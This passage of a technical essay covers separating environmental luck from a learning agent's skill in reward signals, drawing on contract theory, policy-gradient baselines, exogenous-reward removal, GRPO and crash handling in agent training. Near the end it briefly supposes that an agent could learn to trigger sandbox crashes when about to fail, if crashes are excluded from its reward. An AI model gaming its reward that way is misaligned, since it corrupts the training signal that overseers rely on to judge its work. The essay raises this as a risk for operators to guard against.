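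Without a shared shock, individual contracts are better than tournaments. To prove this, Green and Stokey replace a tournament with a contract that pays a worker, for each level of output, the average value of the prizes that output could have won. Workers have the same reason to make an effort, but their pay no longer depends on their rivals' luck. If the shared shock varies enough, tournaments are better, because adding the same amount to every output leaves the ranking unchanged. With very many workers, a tournament does about as well as a contract written by an employer who can observe the shock.

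The best tournament also does not depend on the distribution of the shock, which Green and Stokey consider an advantage in nonstationary environments. A training step that ranks several answers to the same ticket has a similar advantage. However, relative measures create an incentive to make peers look worse.

### When a shock changes how much effort matters

The calculation above assumes that the shock adds the same amount whatever the worker does. Magill and Quinzii (2006), in *Common shocks and relative compensation*, derive a condition that covers other kinds of shock. For a given output y, it compares a higher effort e with a lower effort e′ when the shared shock is η:

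p(y | e, η) / p(y | e′, η)

This ratio measures how strongly the output indicates high effort. If the ratio falls as conditions improve, pay for that output should fall when the peers do better, and if it rises, pay should rise. A shock that only adds to output always makes the ratio fall as conditions improve. When good conditions also make effort more productive, the direction can differ between high and low outputs.

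Celentani and Loveira (2006), in *A simple explanation of the relative performance evaluation puzzle*, give an example with two managers who run separate firms. Times are good with a probability of 60%. In good times, effort raises a manager's chance of success from 20% to 40%, but in bad times it raises it only from 15% to 20%. The cheapest contract that makes effort worthwhile pays a manager these amounts:

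| | Other manager fails | Other manager succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| This manager succeeds | 1.95 | 2.03 |
| This manager fails | 1.00 | 0.91 |

A successful manager earns *more* if the other one succeeds too. Two successes suggest that times are good, which is when effort makes the most difference. From Celentani and Loveira's probabilities, we calculate that two successes are 1.87 times as likely with this manager's effort as without it, while a success by this manager alone is only 1.73 times as likely. Subtracting the other manager's result would therefore move pay in the wrong direction in the first row.

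The same problem can arise with the support agent. If the refund tool is down, good and bad answers to refund tickets all fail, so these tickets contain no information about the agent's policy. Adding the average loss back to the score makes the month look normal but cannot recover that information, so it would be better to leave those tickets out of the comparison. In the ticket example, harder tickets instead widened the gap between the two versions, which a fixed 15-point correction doesn't account for.

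### Pay for luck

In practice, many firms don't filter out shared shocks. Magill and Quinzii cite a survey in which only 20% of large US companies explicitly used relative performance to set their chief executives' pay. Stock options rarely adjusted for the market, so executives earned more when share prices rose generally during the 1990s boom.

Economists disagree about whether pay for luck is a mistake. Chaigneau and colleagues cite evidence that it is most common in badly governed firms, which suggests that it is a mistake, but they also list several models in which it makes sense. In Oyer's model, workers get better outside offers when the economy is strong and renegotiating contracts is costly, so pay that follows the economy helps a firm keep its staff. In a model by Gopalan, Milbourn and Song, tying a chief executive's pay to the industry's results encourages the executive to choose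 the right amount of exposure to that industry.

Oyer's reason has no obvious counterpart for software, which gets no outside job offers, but the second reason does apply. Suppose the support agent can choose between two refund tools, one of which often breaks down. The agent cannot prevent a breakdown, but it can use the other tool. If the operator removes the effect of every breakdown from the reward, training gives the agent no incentive to switch.

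Celentani and Loveira also cite evidence that firms protect executives from bad luck while rewarding them for good luck. An operator may accidentally do the same by looking for environmental causes only when the score has fallen. If the shared shock in the worked example follows a normal distribution, removing only the bad shocks raises the average score by about 1.2 units even if the system hasn't improved. To avoid this, the operator should apply the correction in good months too.

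### A learning algorithm does not need insurance

The economic case for filtering rests largely on workers' dislike of risk. The workers in Green and Stokey's model prefer a certain income to a gamble with the same average, so the employer has to pay them more if their pay is noisy. A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm maximises the average return, so it needs no extra reward for accepting risk. A shock that adds the same amount to the return of every action also doesn't change which action is best.

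Filtering out such a shock only makes the training signal less noisy, which is also the purpose of baselines in training, but it can still save a lot of data. In the worked example, reducing the variance from 13 to 4.9 cuts the number of episodes needed for the same precision by about 62%.

Employers can value precision even when a worker is indifferent to risk. Chaigneau and colleagues show that if such a worker's pay cannot fall below zero, a more precise measure can still reduce the wage bill, although the benefit shrinks towards zero when the worker needs little incentive to make an effort. This benefit doesn't carry over to a learning algorithm either, because there is no wage bill to reduce.

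The comparison with insurance also leaves out a stronger reason to filter, which is that filtering can remove bias. In the ticket example, the month was a confounder, so the raw comparison was biased as well as noisy, and more tickets would not have corrected the bias.

### Coping with change as part of the job

Filtering can also excuse a system for failing to adapt. Suppose the support agent used to solve 80% of refund tickets. The refund tool then starts requiring a second approval, and the agent's success rate falls to 30% because it never requests one. A frozen copy also solves 30%, so a comparison with that copy attributes the whole 50-point drop to the environment. But if a retrained version that requests the approval solves 75%, most of the loss was avoidable.

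Let V*(E) be the return of the best policy the operator could obtain for environment E. The fall for an unchanged policy π is then

V(π, E₁) − V(π, E₂) = [V*(E₁) − V*(E₂)] + [(V*(E₂) − V(π, E₂)) − (V*(E₁) − V(π, E₁))].

The first bracket is the change in what is achievable, and the second is how much further the system has fallen behind that. If the best achievable rate was 80% under the old rules and is 75% under the new ones, the two parts are 5 and 45 points. Nobody knows V* exactly, but a retrained version's score gives a lower bound.

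Correcting the scores by adding 50 points to every refund ticket preserves the 45-point difference between requesting the approval and not requesting it, so the agent can still learn. Counting every affected ticket as solved removes that difference, so the agent has no reason to learn.

Behdin and colleagues argue that many deployed systems should never stop learning. They call a deployment *measurable* if the system cannot reach the best possible policy but still receives a reward signal that shows how well it is doing. They consider it wasteful to freeze such a system and wait for people to retrain it. Their argument does not cover systems that have nothing more to learn, such as a checkers program that has solved the game.

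Behdin and colleagues illustrate the argument with a simulated pendulum whose joint slowly rusts, so that lifting it takes more and more force. One agent keeps learning throughout a single run of 250,000 steps. They save a copy of its policy every 30,000 steps and run these frozen copies without further learning. On an ordinary pendulum, the frozen policies eventually do as well as the learning agent. On the rusting one, they get worse while the learning agent stays close to the best possible performance. This pattern appears across 30 runs. The loss was therefore mostly a failure to adapt, and correcting the frozen policies' scores for rust would have excused it. The test is a toy problem designed to make this point, and Behdin and colleagues acknowledge that tuning the learning rate might narrow the gap.

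Behdin and colleagues' commercial examples are larger but harder to interpret. Cursor Tab's online training reduced the number of suggestions shown by 21% and raised the acceptance rate by 28%. They do not compare it with a system trained in the same way and then frozen, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from continuing to learn. At Lyft, online learning brought in over $30 million a year in extra revenue. Lyft tested the system with *switchback experiments*, which alternate between policies over time so that the policies do not compete for the same drivers.

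One objection is that companies already retrain their systems periodically to adapt them. Behdin and colleagues accept that retraining can count as continual learning if the system itself decides when to do it, but they think schedules set by people limit how quickly the system can respond. Another objection is that people can test a fixed policy thoroughly before releasing it. Behdin and colleagues reply that a fixed policy can become unsafe as its environment changes. This is a good reason to keep checking it, but it does not show that a policy that changes every few hours is safer, since each update can introduce a new fault.

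Their position also depends on a reward signal that the operator can trust. A system that keeps learning from a broken sensor or a changed grader will adapt to the fault, so continual learning makes it more urgent to check those.

### Forgetting old evidence

A system can follow a changing environment by giving old evidence less weight. *ParetoBandit* (Taberner-Miller, 2026) applies this to a router, a program that sends each request to one of several language models. These models are part of the router's environment. The router learns from a score for each answer and tries to keep the average cost within a budget.

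ParetoBandit multiplies the weight of past evidence by 0.997 with every request. Evidence from 333 requests ago counts 37% as much as new evidence, and evidence from 1,000 requests ago counts 5%. If every request provides one observation, an average with these weights is never more precise than an ordinary average of about 670 observations, however long the router runs. A factor closer to 1 makes the estimate steadier but slower to adjust when conditions change.

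In one test, Taberner-Miller lowered the scores of Mistral-Large, one of the router's three models, by about 18% for 608 requests without changing its price. With a moderate budget, the router reduced Mistral-Large's share of requests from 71% to 50%. After the model's quality returned to normal, its share rose only to 54% over the next 608 requests, and the average reward reached 97.5% of its original level. A version without a budget limit kept its average reward steady by sending more requests to an expensive model, which raised costs by 24.2%, so the reward alone would not have revealed a problem.

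A version that forgot old evidence but lacked the budget controller spent 2.62 times its limit under the tightest budget, even before any prices changed. As evidence about expensive models fades, the router becomes less certain about them and tries them again. The largest quality gain in the experiments, 0.071 on a scale from 0 to 1, followed a price cut that made a better model affordable, so it is not evidence of recovery from a decline in quality. All the tests used previously recorded scores and artificial changes, without the delays and noise of real user feedback.

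Preferences can change too. *Meta-Learning Preferences for Multilingual LLM Alignment* (2026) cites a method that gives exponentially less weight to older preference data when training language models. In *PREFER*, Roy, Capponi and Goyal (2026) describe a system that summarises product reviews and updates an estimate of what each user wants. The estimate assigns a weight to each of ten themes found in the reviews. After each summary, the system compares the user's rating with a moving average of that user's earlier ratings. It increases the weights of the themes in the summary if the rating is above the average and reduces them if it is below.

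In a simulation, a user's main interest gradually moved from one theme to another, and the system's estimate of that interest lagged behind. The estimate recovered better when the system chose review sentences with some randomness than when it always chose those that best matched its current estimate. Always choosing the best matches gives a system little feedback about other themes.

When preferences were stable, updating raised a normalised measure of the match between those preferences and the chosen sentences from 0.101 to 0.398. But these tests generated the ratings from the same list of themes the system used. When Roy and colleagues used three more independent sources of simulated feedback, updating raised the average rating by only 0.002 to 0.022 on a scale from 0 to 1.

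A moving average can also hide a real decline. If the average moves 10% of the way towards each new rating, and ratings fall by 0.001 per round because the system is getting worse, the latest rating settles at about 0.01 below the average. After 500 rounds, ratings have fallen by 0.5, but the difference that drives the updates is still about 0.01. Discounting old evidence has the same weakness, because it doesn't distinguish between a changed environment, a changed grader and a worse policy.

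### One score for training and another for deployment

An adjusted score can hide harm to users. In the ticket example, adjusting for the harder mix raises the new version's score from 68% to 82.4%, and it may well deserve credit for that. But unsolved tickets rose from 200 to 320 per thousand, and the extra 120 customers still have their problems whether or not the agent could have done better.

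The operator should therefore use separate scores for the two decisions. The training score can remove effects that the system should not learn from. The deployment score should count what happened to users, including the effects of hard tickets and broken tools. The operator should set a minimum acceptable deployment score in advance. If the score falls below it, the operator can send hard tickets to people or restrict what the agent handles. Restoring the old version would not help in the ticket example if that version would have solved only 65%. Behdin and colleagues likewise recommend continuously monitoring performance and safety limits, with a fallback policy ready in case the learning system behaves unexpectedly.

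A change in goals needs a different response from a change in how the world works. If the refund tool requires another approval, the goal is still to solve the ticket, and retraining can teach the agent the extra step. If the company decides that short conversations now matter more, retraining on the old reward would teach the agent the wrong priorities. Revising the reward can cause problems too. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that refining the reward repeatedly keeps it closer to the policy's current behaviour but also makes the objective change over time. The policy and its evaluator then influence each other. Scores from before and after a revision are comparable only if the operator rescores the old work under the new reward.

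When a drop has several causes, the operator should respond to each one separately. In the earlier example, where the total fell 20 points to 60%, the operator should have adjusted for the 15 points due to harder tickets and penalised the system for the other 5.

| Cause of the drop | Response | Training score | Deployment decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instrument fault | Repair the instrument | Rescore the affected work or leave it out | Have people check recent work until the repair is complete |
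| Harder mix of cases | Adjust for the mix | Compare versions on the same mix | Send hard cases elsewhere if too many users go without help |
| Changed dynamics | Retrain in the new conditions | Keep avoidable failures in the reward | Use a fallback until a retrained version passes its tests |
| Changed goals | Revise the reward | Rescore old work under the new rule | Judge the current system by the new goals |
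| Worse policy | Penalise the system | Count the policy's share of the loss in full | Restore an earlier version if it does better in current conditions |

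## Removing the environment's share from the training signal

Once an operator has decided which environmental effects should not count for or against the support agent, the training procedure has to remove them from the training signal. It usually does this by subtracting a reference value, called a *baseline*, from the return before updating the policy. The difference, called the *advantage*, measures how much better an action did than the baseline for its situation. A suitable baseline removes the effect of harder tickets without changing what the agent learns on average, but an unsuitable one can also remove the signal the agent should learn from.

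### Why subtracting a baseline is safe

Consider a single decision in situation s. The policy π has adjustable parameters θ and takes action a with probability π(a | s), and the action brings an average return r(s, a). The policy's expected return is a sum over the possible actions:

J = Σ π(a | s) r(s, a)

To improve the policy, training needs the gradient ∇J, which gives the change in J for a small change in each parameter. Only π depends on θ, and ∇π equals π ∇log π, so

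∇J = Σ π(a | s) ∇log π(a | s) r(s, a).

This is an average over the actions the policy takes, so the procedure can estimate it without knowing r in advance. The procedure, called the *policy gradient*, lets the system act, multiplies the observed return by ∇log π(a | s), and moves the parameters a little in that direction. In a longer episode, the same formula applies at every step, with the sum of the later rewards as the return.

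Now subtract a baseline b(s) that may depend on the situation but not on the action. The average update changes by

−Σ π(a | s) ∇log π(a | s) b(s) = −b(s) ∇Σ π(a | s) = −b(s) ∇1 = 0.

The probabilities of all the actions add up to 1, so equal pushes on every action cancel out. The same proof applies when the reward falls equally for all actions.

Suppose the support agent asks a clarifying question half the time and answers immediately the other half. A single parameter controls the choice, and ∇log π is +0.5 after asking and −0.5 after answering. Asking earns 80 points and answering earns 70, until a change in the environment lowers both rewards by 50 points.

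| Returns for asking and answering | Baseline | Update after asking | Update after answering | Average update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 and 70 | None | +40 | −35 | +2.5 |
| 80 and 70 | 75 | +2.5 | +2.5 | +2.5 |
| 30 and 20 | 75, now out of date | −22.5 | +27.5 | +2.5 |
| 30 and 20 | 25 | +2.5 | +2.5 | +2.5 |

The average update favours asking by the same amount in every row. But with the outdated baseline, both actions score below expectations, so each episode pushes the agent away from the action it just took. The updates have a standard deviation of 25, so their average takes about 400 episodes to reach two standard errors above zero. A uniform fall in reward therefore adds noise but no bias to *on-policy* training, in which the policy learns only from actions it has just taken.

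The baseline must not depend on the action. If the agent usually scores 80 points after asking and 70 after answering, and the operator subtracts those usual scores, every update is zero and the agent learns nothing.

The fall in reward also has to be the same for every episode. Suppose slow software reduces the reward by 5 points per message, and asking a question adds three messages. Asking now earns 15 points less than before relative to answering at once, which makes answering at once the better choice. On-policy training will correctly teach the agent to stop asking. If the operator doesn't want that, because the software will be repaired next week, they have to change the reward, since a baseline cannot prevent it.

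### Data pooled across months

Bias can arise when the training data come from several periods. Suppose an agent can handle a ticket with action A or B, and the operator has logs of the same number of tickets from an easy month and a hard month. The agent chose A for 90% of tickets in the easy month and 10% in the hard month.

| | Easy month | Hard month | Both months pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success with A | 90% | 40% | 85% |
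| Success with B | 92% | 44% | 48.8% |
| Average of all tickets in the month | 90.2% | 43.6% | |
| A minus the month's average | −0.2 | −3.6 | −0.54 |
| B minus the month's average | +1.8 | +0.4 | +0.54 |

B is better in both months, but A looks far better in the pooled data because the agent used it mostly when tickets were easy. The month is a confounder, as it was in the comparison of the old and new versions of the agent. Training on the pooled returns will push the policy towards A. Subtracting the overall average of 66.9% does not help, because it lowers both actions' scores equally and leaves the 36.2-point gap between them.

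The proof does not cover this case, because it assumes that the policy being trained chose the actions. In the pooled log, A's frequency depends on the month, so the pushes no longer cancel across months. Subtracting each month's average removes the difference between the months and puts B ahead again.

The corrected gap is 1.08 points, although B's true lead is 2 points in one month and 4 in the other. The gap shrinks because each month's average comes mostly from the action the agent chose more often that month, so that action's average score is close to the month's average. If p is the share of tickets on which the agent chose A in a month, and g is B's lead, the month contributes p(1 − p)g to B's corrected score. This is never negative when B is better, so B correctly ranks above A whenever it is better in both months and the agent tried both actions in at least one of them.

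But the contribution is zero if p is 0 or 1. If the old version always used A and the new version always used B, subtracting each month's average leaves zero for both actions, and the operator cannot tell from the logs which is better. The operator can prevent this by having the agent occasionally choose the action it otherwise wouldn't.

Another remedy is to weight each ticket by the probability of its action under the policy being trained, divided by the probability the agent gave that action at the time. For a policy that uses each action half the time, a ticket on which the agent chose A in the hard month gets a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5. The weighted success rates are 65% for A and 68% for B, which recovers B's average lead of 3 points. As with reweighting by kind of ticket, the largest weights fall on the rarest cases, so this estimate is noisier.

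These weights need accurate records of the action probabilities, which can be hard to get for a language model. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, describes two versions of this problem. First, the software that generates text and the software that trains the model can assign different probabilities to the same token. In training on mathematics, science and code, the developers drop any token for which the two probabilities differ by more than a factor of two. Second, a component that selected which earlier text the model attends to could give different results on identical inputs. With that component, performance collapsed after a few training steps.

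The other problem is that the model's weights can change before an agent finishes a long task. Storing every earlier version to recompute the token probabilities would be impractical, so the developers save the probabilities as the model generates the text. They ignore tokens whose probability has since changed too much, and discard an attempt if the oldest model version used in it is too far behind the current one. *GLM-5* acknowledges that the method introduces some bias in return for stability. Discarding old attempts also limits how many different environments can be in one batch, as Cursor's five-hour training cycle does.

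### Baselines that take the environment's course into account

A monthly average is a crude baseline because conditions also change from hour to hour. *Variance Reduction for Reinforcement Learning in Input-Driven Environments* (Mao, Bojja Venkatakrishnan and colleagues, 2018) presents a finer one for environments with an *input process*, a sequence of events that affects the system's states and rewards but that the system cannot affect. Examples are jobs arriving at a data centre, wind blowing against a walking robot, and the changing speed of an internet connection.

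Their simplest example is a program that sends each incoming job to one of two servers. The servers are equally fast, so the best policy is to choose the shorter queue. But some jobs are much larger than others, and a burst of large jobs can make a good choice look bad. Suppose the shorter queue earns −50 points if a burst follows and −10 if it does not, while the longer queue earns −55 and −15. If bursts follow half the time and the program chooses each queue equally often, an ordinary baseline is the average score, −32.5. Subtracting it gives the shorter queue an advantage of −17.5 when a burst follows and the longer queue an advantage of +17.5 when none does.

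An *input-dependent baseline* uses the inputs that arrived after the action. It is −52.5 when a burst followed and −12.5 when none did, so choosing the shorter queue always gets +2.5 and choosing the longer one always gets −2.5. The policy could not have known about the burst when it acted, but the training procedure computes the baseline after the episode, when the whole input sequence is known.

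The proof is an extension of the earlier one. Let z be the sequence of inputs from the action onwards. Since the system cannot affect the inputs, z is independent of the action once we know what the system observed when it acted. For every possible sequence z, the baseline b(s, z) is therefore the same for all actions, and its contribution to the average update is

b(s, z) Σ ∇π(a | s) = 0.

Averaging over all the sequences still gives zero. If the action could change z, the actions' probabilities given z would no longer be π(a | s), and the last step would fail.

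Such a baseline can save a great deal of data. Suppose the environment gives returns a standard deviation of 30 points, everything else adds noise with a standard deviation of 5, and one action is truly 5 points better than another. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a test at the 5% level, the number of episodes needed for each action is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance / 5².

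Without a correction, the variance is 30² + 5² = 925 and n is about 580 episodes. If the baseline removes the environment's effect completely, the variance is 25 and n is about 16. If it removes only 90% of the environmental variance, the total is 90 + 25 = 115 and n is about 72, more than four times as many episodes as with complete removal.

The baseline is hard to learn because the same sequence of inputs hardly ever occurs twice. Mao and colleagues first tried a neural network that reads the whole sequence, but it did little better than an ordinary baseline. They then repeated each sequence several times during training. One version of their method trains a separate baseline for each of ten fixed sequences. Another keeps generating new sequences and adapts a general baseline to each one, using a few episodes. It adapts the baseline on half of these episodes, applies it to the other half,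 then swaps the halves. Fitting and applying the baseline on the same episodes could introduce bias, just as fitting a poker value function to the hands it corrects made every player seem to win.

In the two-server example, the new baseline reduced the variance of the updates by a factor of 50 and raised the reward in tests by 33%. Mao and colleagues also tested simulated robots that had to walk in gusting wind, run across floating tiles or follow a moving target with an arm. With the new baseline, the final rewards ranged from 25% higher to three times as high as with the ordinary one. On a harder load-balancing task and on video streaming, where a program chooses the picture quality, the gain was 25% to 33%. On both tasks, the learned policies did worse than traditional hand-written rules when trained with the ordinary baseline, but better when trained with the new one. All these tests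 used input sequences that were not used in training, so the policies had not simply memorised the repeated ones.

An operator can repeat inputs in a simulator or replay a recording, but cannot repeat live customer traffic. Mao and colleagues leave learning from unrepeatable inputs as an open problem. The operator of a live support agent could still make a rougher correction by recording outages, queue lengths and ticket types, then predicting the usual return under those conditions. The prediction has to come from other episodes and should use only conditions that the agent did not influence.

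### Removing rewards that the system cannot affect

Some learning methods do not use a baseline. Q-learning, for example, estimates the long-run value of each action directly. In *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, Dietterich, Trimponias and Chen (2018) remove the environment's share from the reward itself, which works with any learning method.

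They divide the state of the world into two parts. The *exogenous* part x develops on its own, so its next value depends only on its present one. The *endogenous* part e depends on the system's actions and possibly on x as well. They assume that the reward is a sum of two terms:

reward = r_exo(x) + r_end(e, x, a)

One of their examples is a self-driving car that earns more reward for a faster trip to the office. Traffic, which the car does not control, affects its reward more than the route it chooses does. The total value of a state is the sum of the values of its exogenous and endogenous rewards. The exogenous part is the same under every policy, so the policy that earns the most endogenous reward also earns the most total reward, and training can ignore r_exo.

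An algorithm can identify the exogenous variables during training, so nobody has to know them in advance. The system first trains on the full reward while recording its states, actions and rewards. The algorithm then searches this record for combinations of state variables whose next values can be predicted from their present ones, without using the action or the rest of the state. Finally, a linear regression predicts the reward from these combinations, and the system continues training on the *residual*, which is the reward minus the prediction.

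Dietterich and colleagues tested this on a mobile-phone network. The system set the signal strength at which a phone may switch to another frequency band, and its reward fell as the share of users with slow connections rose. That share depends heavily on how many people are using the network. The researchers built a simulator from five days of hourly data on 105 network cells. Training on the residual reached its final performance after 165 steps. Ordinary Q-learning had achieved 73% of that improvement by then and needed another 90 steps to catch up.

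Removing the exogenous reward can also slow learning. Suppose busy days bring long queues, which lower customers' ratings, but also easier tickets, which raise them. The two effects partly cancel, so the ratings stay fairly level. If the operator removes only the effect of the queues, the remaining ratings swing more from day to day than before. In general, with B_exo and B_end as the exogenous and endogenous returns, removal reduces the variance only if

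Var(B_exo) > −2 Cov(B_exo, B_end).

Dietterich and colleagues built an artificial task that violates this condition, with 0.235 on its left side and 0.388 on its right. As they expected, Q-learning was slower when they removed the exogenous reward they had designed. But when they used their algorithms to search for exogenous variables, the algorithms found more of them than the researchers had known about, and learning was as fast as with the full reward.

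Assuming that the reward is a sum is less restrictive than it looks, because the second term can also depend on the exogenous state. Suppose traffic adds 20 minutes to the motorway route and 5 minutes to the side streets. The training procedure can subtract the same number of minutes from both routes, but the 15-minute difference must stay in the reward because the car learns from it which route to choose. This is also why a fixed correction for harder tickets is safe for training even if hard tickets widen the gap between good and bad answers.

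The proof covers a fixed number of steps, and the assumption fails when the system decides how long it is exposed to the environment. In the earlier example, the agent lost 5 points per message because the software was slow. Although the software's speed is exogenous, the total penalty is not, because the agent could reduce it by sending fewer messages. Removing the penalty could therefore change which policy is best.

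Trimponias and Dietterich extended this work in *Reinforcement Learning with Exogenous States and Rewards* (2023), which again assumes that the reward is a sum of two terms. The algorithms that Dietterich and colleagues tested also assume that the observed variables are linear mixtures of the exogenous and endogenous parts of the state. The linear assumption is plausible for some sensor data but fits a customer's message poorly, so for language models it is easier to compare several answers to the same message.

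### Comparing answers to the same prompt

Many developers train language models with *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO). The model answers the same prompt several times, and the group's average reward is the baseline for each answer. The prompt's difficulty affects all the answers equally, so subtracting the baseline cancels it.

Suppose the support agent tries a hard ticket eight times and succeeds twice, then tries an easy one eight times and succeeds six times. Each success earns 1 and each failure earns 0.

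| | Hard ticket, 2 of 8 solved | Easy ticket, 6 of 8 solved |
|---|---|---|
| Group average | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Advantage of a success | +0.75 | +0.25 |
| Advantage of a failure | −0.25 | −0.75 |
| Sum of all eight advantages | 0 | 0 |

A month with more hard tickets lowers the average reward, but the advantages in each group still add up to zero. The agent gets more credit for solving a ticket it usually fails and a larger penalty for failing one it usually solves.

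Each answer is compared with a group average that includes it, so the average is not strictly independent of the action. In a group of eight, subtracting this average gives exactly 7/8 of the result of subtracting the average of the other seven answers, so the updates are slightly smaller but have the same direction.

GRPO is harder to use on live traffic because a real customer sends a ticket once and receives one answer. The operator needs a simulator or recorded tasks that the agent can repeat, and both have weaknesses.

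A team's performance without one of its agents can also serve as a baseline for that agent's reward. In *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*, Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) train two language models together. A Thinker writes out its reasoning on a maths problem, and a Solver reads it and gives the final answer. For the Thinker, the Solver is part of the environment. If both receive the same reward, the Thinker gets credit for problems that the Solver would have solved alone. They therefore also have the Solver answer alone and subtract that result from the pair's reward. This leaves the Thinker's average update unchanged, provided the solo answer does not depend on what the Thinker wrote.

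A single solo answer is a noisy baseline, however. If the Solver is right 50% of the time alone and 55% of the time in the pair, the average squared size of the training signal is 0.55 without a baseline. Subtracting an independent solo result lowers it only to 0.50, while subtracting the pair's average success rate would lower it to about 0.25. Li and colleagues state that their method reduces the variance only when the solo result is a better baseline than zero.

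In the main comparison, the method beat a shared reward on MATH500, a set of 500 problems, for all four models tested, but only by 1.0 to 2.2 points. On AMC23, a smaller set, its results ranged from 15 points better to 12.5 points worse. Part of any gain may come from the extra computation the method used. For the support agent, a similar baseline could come from running a frozen copy on the same tickets, ideally several times, and averaging the results.

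### Dividing by the group's standard deviation

The original version of GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Dividing by the standard deviation makes rewards with different scales comparable, but it also changes how much each prompt counts. For rewards of 0 and 1 and a success rate p, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), which is largest at 50% and shrinks towards 0% and 100%. With four successes in eight, it is 0.5, so the division doubles the advantages. With one success in eight, it is about 0.33, so the division roughly triples them. Prompts that the model nearly always solves or nearly always fails therefore gain weight relative to those it solves about half the time.

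As a result, training no longer maximizes the average success rate. In large groups, the expected update for a prompt is ∇p / √(p(1 − p)), which is the gradient of 2 arcsin(√p) rather than of p. These two objectives can conflict. Suppose a change in the policy would raise success from 50% to 52% on half of the tickets and lower it from 5% to 4% on the other half. Average success would rise by half a percentage point. But dividing by √(p(1 − p)) multiplies the 2-point gain by 2 and the 1-point loss by about 4.6, so the loss outweighs the gain and the update would push the policy away from this change.

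Dividing by the group's standard deviation reintroduces an effect of the environment. If a rule change lowers the success rate on refund tickets from 50% to 5%, subtracting the group average still cancels the drop, but the division gives refund tickets more than twice the weight they had before, relative to other tickets. That may be useful if the operator wants the agent to concentrate on what has become difficult, but the operator should choose it deliberately.

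Dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies small differences between the scores of different answers. If four answers score 0.70 and four score 0.71, their advantages become −1 and +1, the same as for four complete failures and four complete successes. If the difference of 0.01 is only noise from the grader, that noise affects training as much as a real difference between failure and success would.

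*GLM-5* describes both versions. The developers divide by the standard deviation when training on reasoning problems, with 32 answers in each group. When training agents that write code and search the web, they subtract only the average.

### Crashes and outages during training

Subtracting the group's average reward removes only what all the attempts have in common. If an outage makes all eight attempts at a ticket fail, every advantage is zero, so the operator wastes some computing time but the policy does not change.

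An outage that hits only some of the attempts is worse than one that hits them all. Suppose the agent would have solved a ticket in six of eight attempts, but the refund tool goes down during four of them, including three that would have succeeded. The agent now has three successes and five failures, for an average of 0.375. The three attempts that failed only because of the outage each get an advantage of −0.375 when they should have received +0.25. The one failed attempt that the outage didn't affect also gets −0.375, which is half the penalty it should have received.

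If outages occur at random, these errors average out over many groups. Outages that ruin a fifth of attempts reduce every action's success rate by a fifth, which makes the differences between actions smaller and noisier but preserves their order.

However, crashes are often not random. Coding agents run programs in *sandboxes*, which are isolated computers, and an attempt that does more work gives the sandbox more chances to fail. Suppose every command has a 2% chance of crashing the sandbox. Without crashes, a careful approach that takes 30 commands would solve 90% of tasks, and a quick one that takes 5 commands would solve 60%.

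| | Careful, 30 commands | Quick, 5 commands |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that finish without a crash | 55% | 90% |
| Success if crashes count as failures | 49% | 54% |
| Success among attempts without a crash | 90% | 60% |

Counting crashes as failures trains the agent to be quick and careless. More data will not correct this, because the error favours the same approach every time.

The developers of GLM-5 therefore record why each attempt failed and exclude failures caused by environment crashes. If more than half of a group's attempts remain, they repeat some of the valid ones to fill the group. Otherwise they drop the whole group. For example, if an outage hit three attempts in a group of eight, they would repeat three valid ones, but if it hit four, they would drop the group. *GLM-5* reports that this rule made training more stable, but gives no figures.

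Repeating attempts can also distort the average, because the repeated ones count twice. If two of five valid attempts succeeded, their average is 0.4, but it becomes 0.25 if the three repeats are all failures and 0.5 if two of them are successes. If the software allows groups of different sizes, averaging only the five valid attempts is simpler.

The same developers also try to keep faults from affecting the reward at all. The servers that generate the model's answers regularly signal that they are working. When one becomes unhealthy, the training system shuts it down and sends retries to the others. The agent's updates use only text the model wrote, so an error message from a tool does not count as one of the model's actions.

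Developers can also remove unreliable tasks before training begins. *Let It Flow* (2025), the report on the agent model ROME, describes filtering a pool of about 60,000 candidate tasks. The developers removed tasks that relied on unstable outside services, such as websites that limit the number of requests or block certain addresses. They also removed tasks whose tests did not match their instructions, and kept about 2,000 of moderate difficulty. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) describes a similar check of 14,399 tasks for agents that work through a command line. A language model first checked each task for defects, and a capable agent then had to show that the task could be solved. The resulting collection contains 3,500 tasks, according to its name, or about a quarter of the original pool.

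Screening catches faults built into a task, such as a test that rejects correct solutions. Developers also need to record the reasons for failures, because screening cannot catch a server that fails halfway through an otherwise sound task.

The recorded reason for a failure does not always show whether the environment or the agent caused it. A sandbox may crash because of faulty hardware or because the agent started a program that used up all the memory. An attempt may run out of time because the server was slow or because the agent repeated the same search forty times. Excluding every crash and timeout would excuse the agent's own mistakes, and an agent could learn to cause crashes when it was about to fail. Logging the time spent waiting for servers separately from the time the agent used helps distinguish these cases, as does noting whether other agents' sandboxes on the same machine failed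 too.

An operator should also consider whether users will meet the same faults. The agent learns nothing useful from a crash in a sandbox that exists only for training. But a deployed search agent will run into websites that limit requests, and it should learn to wait and try again, which it has no chance to do if it trains only on tasks without such limits.

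## Separating skill from luck within one episode

Subtracting a baseline or group average often leaves one number for a whole attempt. In GRPO, for example, every word of a successful answer gets the same credit. But an attempt can succeed through luck despite a poor choice, or fail despite some good ones. To reward the right choices, the training procedure has to divide the return between the system's actions and events outside the system's control.

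### The environment as a second player

Pan and Schölkopf (2024), in *Skill or Luck?*, treat the environment as an imaginary second player called nature. The agent acts, and nature then picks the next state with fixed probabilities. Let V(s) be the average return from state s onwards under the agent's policy, and Q(s, a) the average return after taking action a there. Each player's move then has an advantage:

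A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s) for the agent

B(s, a, s′) = V(s′) − (average of V over all the states that could have followed) for nature

A is the usual advantage with V(s) as its baseline, and a positive B means the agent had good luck. If a step brings reward r, the two add up to r + V(s′) − V(s). When we sum over the episode, all the values between the first state and the last cancel, which leaves

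return = V(s₀) + sum of all A + sum of all B.

(If later rewards are discounted, the later terms shrink accordingly.) The equation holds exactly for every single episode.

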